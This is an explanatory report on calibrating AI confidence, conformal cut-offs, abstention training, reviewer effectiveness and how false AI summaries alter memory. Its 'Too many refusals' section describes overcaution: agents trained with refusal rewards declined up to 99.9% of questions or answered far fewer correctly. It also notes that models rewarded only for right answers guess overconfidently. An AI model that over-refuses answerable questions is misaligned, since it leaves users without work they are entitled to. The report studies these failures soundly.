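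| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| 90% | 80 | 24 | 30% |

If the company took the stated figures at face value, it would expect error rates of 5% and 10% and accept everything. Both measured rates are above 10%, so it should review everything. But these rates are estimates, and with 18 errors in 120 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

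Recalibration doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. A reviewer would still have to read all 120 answers in the top group to find the 18 errors.

The sample also has to come from the collection in use. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were right. Using its predictions as confidence scores cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.07 on HotpotQA, the question set they trained it on, but only from 0.46 to 0.24 on six other datasets. An ECE of 0.24 is far too high for a rule that depends on a 10% cut-off.

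The people who label the sample also need to read whole files, because recalibration can't correct for an answer key based only on the 2023 contract.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a cut-off that keeps the average rate of a chosen kind of error below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it works with any model and any risk score, under conditions explained below. With 200 labelled answers and a target of 5%, the procedure is:

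1. Sort the answers from lowest to highest risk.
2. Loosen the cut-off step by step, so that it accepts more answers, and count the accepted errors.
3. Keep the loosest cut-off for which accepted errors + 1 ≤ 0.05 × 201.

Since 0.05 × 201 is 10.05, the cut-off may accept up to nine errors. The added 1 allows for the next answer, which is unlabelled and may be wrong.

The proof assumes that the records are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 201 records is equally likely. If someone had labelled the new answer too, they could have chosen a cut-off that accepts at most ten errors among all 201. The new answer would be as likely as any other to be one of those errors, so the chance that it is an accepted error would be at most 10/201, or just under 5%. The real cut-off is at least as strict as this one, so it can't raise that chance.

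The target applies to the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong. The error rate among the accepted answers can be much higher, as these two invented outcomes show:

| Answers accepted, out of 200 | Accepted errors | Share of all answers | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9 | 4.5% | 5% |
| 60 | 9 | 4.5% | 15% |

Both outcomes meet the target, as does a system that accepts no answers. But someone who sees only the accepted answers would find three times as many errors per answer in the second outcome.

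The simple procedure can't control the error rate among accepted answers, because it requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter. A stricter cut-off can't increase the number of accepted errors, but it can raise the error rate among the answers that remain, as with the risk-coverage curves described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. Their repair replaces the loss at each cut-off with the highest loss at that cut-off or any stricter one, but it is useful only if the original loss came close to meeting the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the property matters because it makes the procedure stable, so other procedures can also have a guarantee if they are stable enough.

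Tied scores can make the method useless. In the recalibration example, the 120 answers with the lowest risk contain 18 errors, twice the number allowed, and no cut-off can divide them because they all have the same score. The company would have to review every answer or find a finer-grained score.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

An archive with many versions of each document can easily break the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the 200 labelled files are 20 contracts in ten near-identical versions each. If the model misreads one contract, it probably gets all ten versions wrong, and the next file may belong to a contract that isn't in the sample. The company could instead sample whole contracts and count each as one record. But with only 20 records, the limit is 0.05 × 21 = 1.05, so the cut-off cannot accept any errors.

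New document types cause a similar problem. A cut-off based on typed supply contracts is not guaranteed to work for scanned leases, where the model may make different errors with equally high confidence. Changing the model or the prompt also requires a new sample, because the old scores and errors may no longer apply.

A company can also bias the sample by how it chooses which records to label. If it labels only the answers that reviewers have already opened, it never learns how many accepted answers are wrong. If it leaves out files that labellers find too hard, the cut-off's guarantee does not cover those files, which are the most likely to contain contradictions and gaps. A random sample that includes accepted answers and hard cases avoids both problems.

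Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. Suppose 4% of the files contain an unsigned amendment, and the model confidently gives a wrong answer for every one of them but makes no other errors. Accepting every answer would still meet the 5% target. It would be safer to review any file in which a conflict check finds a disagreement, whatever its risk score.

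### Flags inside a medical summary

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used conformal methods to flag individual sentences in medical summaries. They set two targets:

- At most 15% of summaries should contain a hallucinated sentence without a flag.
- On average, at most 15% of the important sentences missing from a summary should escape the reviewer's attention.

A small model, GPT-5-mini, rated each sentence five times, and the average became its score. The larger GPT-5 labelled the sentences used to set the cut-offs. For omissions, the method pointed to sentences in the source that seemed important and absent from the summary. It met both targets on average in all five tasks, but the amount of text to review varied greatly:

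| Task | Average sentences in the source | Summary sentences flagged as possible hallucinations | Source sentences flagged as possible omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 7.9 | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52.0 | 13.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 115.3 | 13.5% | 62.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 7.7% | 72.2% |
| Discharge summaries from several notes | 358.5 | 22.6% | 65.7% |

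The hallucination flags look practical because they caught 83% to 95% of the labelled hallucinations and let the reviewer keep the rest of the draft. Withholding whole summaries to meet the same target would have required rejecting 28% to 84% of them, including many without a hallucination.

The omission flags are much less useful for long records. Discharge summaries had an average of 236 flagged source sentences each, or two-thirds of the source, so checking only those sentences saves a reviewer little time over reading the whole source. About 19% of the flagged sentences repeated others because staff had copied text from note to note. Even with this many flags, between 56% and 94% of long documents had at least one unflagged omission.

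Bedi and colleagues also tested existing hallucination detectors with the usual, uncalibrated cut-off of 0.5. In five of seven tests, more than 15% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination. Cut-offs calibrated on one medical field or document length were less reliable on others.

The targets depend on whose labels are used. Two clinicians labelled some of the conversation summaries, and on average 6.7% of omissions went unflagged by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also make the same mistakes. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched GPT-5-mini's mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%.

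### Training a model to report its doubts

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence scores in the first place. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as explained earlier, so Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence q as well, and subtracted a penalty for the distance between q and the result:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.504 − 0.144 = 0.36. No other stated confidence gives a higher average reward. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model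 also increases its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that normally require two specific paragraphs to answer. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Because the model had to deal with missing information, this training is unusually relevant to incomplete records.

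| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the ECE and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The improvement only partly carried over to other datasets, and a model with an ECE of 0.21 still needs recalibration. The other datasets cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, so they don't show how the model would handle contradictory records or superseded versions.

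The new confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, raising AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69. But the average token probability of the answer, taken from the model trained only on right answers, scored slightly higher (0.72). A company that can get token probabilities might therefore do about as well by recalibrating them on its own records, without retraining the model, although the trained confidence was better on the other datasets (0.68 against 0.60).

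Once a model gives calibrated confidence, the user can choose when it should abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of reward, then withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a proof that this is the best policy if the confidence is calibrated. With the costs above and no reviewer, the threshold would be 75%. A user with different costs could set another threshold for the same model.

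Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for sorting records into categories. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right labels are known, developers can train directly on a rule that scores the model's probabilities. This should reach the same result with less random variation. A reward of 1 or 0 is likely to make the model overconfident.

### Too many refusals

Another approach is to score abstentions higher than hallucinations during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a hallucination −1 and an abstention 0. The training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If abstentions and hallucinations both score −1, training doesn't favor either one, and in the *TruthRL* experiments abstention soon fell almost to zero. When abstentions scored 0 instead, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

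Rewarding a model for refusing to answer can make it refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes attempts to train agents that search for information before answering. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions, probably because such an agent rarely succeeds at first. If a right answer earns 1 point and the agent has a 3% chance of finding it, refusing earns more on average. An agent that always refuses then never learns to search.

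Adding unanswerable questions to the training data instead produced a refusal rate of 52.2% in one setup. Agents first trained on example searches had the opposite problem and ignored the unanswerable questions. Rewarding these agents for refusing made the answers they did give more accurate, but they answered far fewer questions correctly.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Model B declines 500 of the same questions, answers the rest and gets 20 wrong. B's error rate on the questions it answers is 4%, compared with A's 10%. But if each refusal carries a penalty of 5 points and each error 20, A's total penalty is 2,000 points and B's is 2,900.

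A refusal leaves the user with less work if it tells them what to do next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline first, then ask a useful question or name the missing information. For the contract file, a reply that the amendment's signature page is missing tells the user which page to find, whereas after "I can't answer that" they would have to read all five records.

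*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six methods for training models to abstain, including *TruthRL* and *Abstain-R1*. All six use tasks with a clear test, such as whether a necessary fact is missing or whether an answer is right. A missing signature page is a gap of this kind. But deciding whether two later emails show that the parties had agreed to keep the 30-day period takes judgment, and training on clear-cut gaps may not teach a model when to abstain on such a question.

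### What reviewers catch

The 10% cut-off assumed that a reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share d, a review is worth its cost when:

p > 2 / (20 × d)

If they catch half, which is a realistic possibility, the cut-off rises to 20%. In a small trial of CARE, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews and, without flags, found an average of 50.4% of the omissions.

With flags, 79.0% of the omissions came to the clinicians' attention, counting every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that rise could be due to chance. The reviews took no longer with flags (11.3 minutes on average, compared with 11.4).

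The final text didn't clearly improve either. An automated check found similar reductions in omissions with and without flags, and clinicians edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not they were flagged. Clinicians found 22.3% of the omissions without help from the flags, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged sentences would have missed these.

Fluent text may be harder to review, which could explain why doctors' edits left more inaccuracies in the model's drafts in the NYU Langone pilot described earlier. AI summaries can also be easy to remember. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people recalled more facts from AI summaries of historical events than from expert-written blog posts or Wikipedia articles. This helps if the summary is accurate, but readers may also remember a clearly stated error.

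### A false summary can change what people remember

In September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno released *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, which tested whether a false summary can distort people's memory of something they saw. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) gives the main results, and volny.centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* describes the procedure.

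Participants watched a short animation in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary written with ChatGPT, one sentence per page. For half of them, the researchers had changed the summary to name the wrong sign. The participants then said which sign they remembered from the video.

Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the false one. Telling readers of the false summary that an AI had written it made no statistically significant difference. According to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, 46.3% of them answered correctly when told it came from an AI, and 43.4% when told a person had written it.

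Only half of the participants read the false summary, and 55.2% of those answered incorrectly, so TecnoAndroid overstates the result when it claims that more than half the sample acquired a false memory. Some of those readers would have been wrong anyway, as 16.4% of the people who read the accurate summary were. The accurate summary may also have reminded some readers of the right sign, so the 38.8-point gap between the groups may overstate the harm the false summary did.

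Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* notes that psychologists have known for decades that later information can change a memory, and the experiment shows that AI summaries can do this too. The researchers also collected 20 unaltered summaries from ChatGPT and Gemini, 19 of which didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. But the memory test measured the effect of a changed detail, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it.

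Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* presents the result as a challenge to the European Union's AI Act, which relies on human overseers to catch errors in high-risk systems. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its participants had to answer from memory, whereas a reviewer can usually open the records. But a manager who read the contract file on Monday and approves a summary on Wednesday without reopening the file is in much the same position as the participants.

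Checking the source seems to help. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a police incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or partly false. The false reports impaired memory of the incident. Actively looking for errors and watching the police camera footage were both largely effective at reducing the harm, though the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial.

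General warnings have performed less well. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their trust in it, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer had no effect, while correcting the false content afterwards worked better. Flagging the contract answer with "the 2024 amendment gives 60 days" is therefore likely to be more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes.
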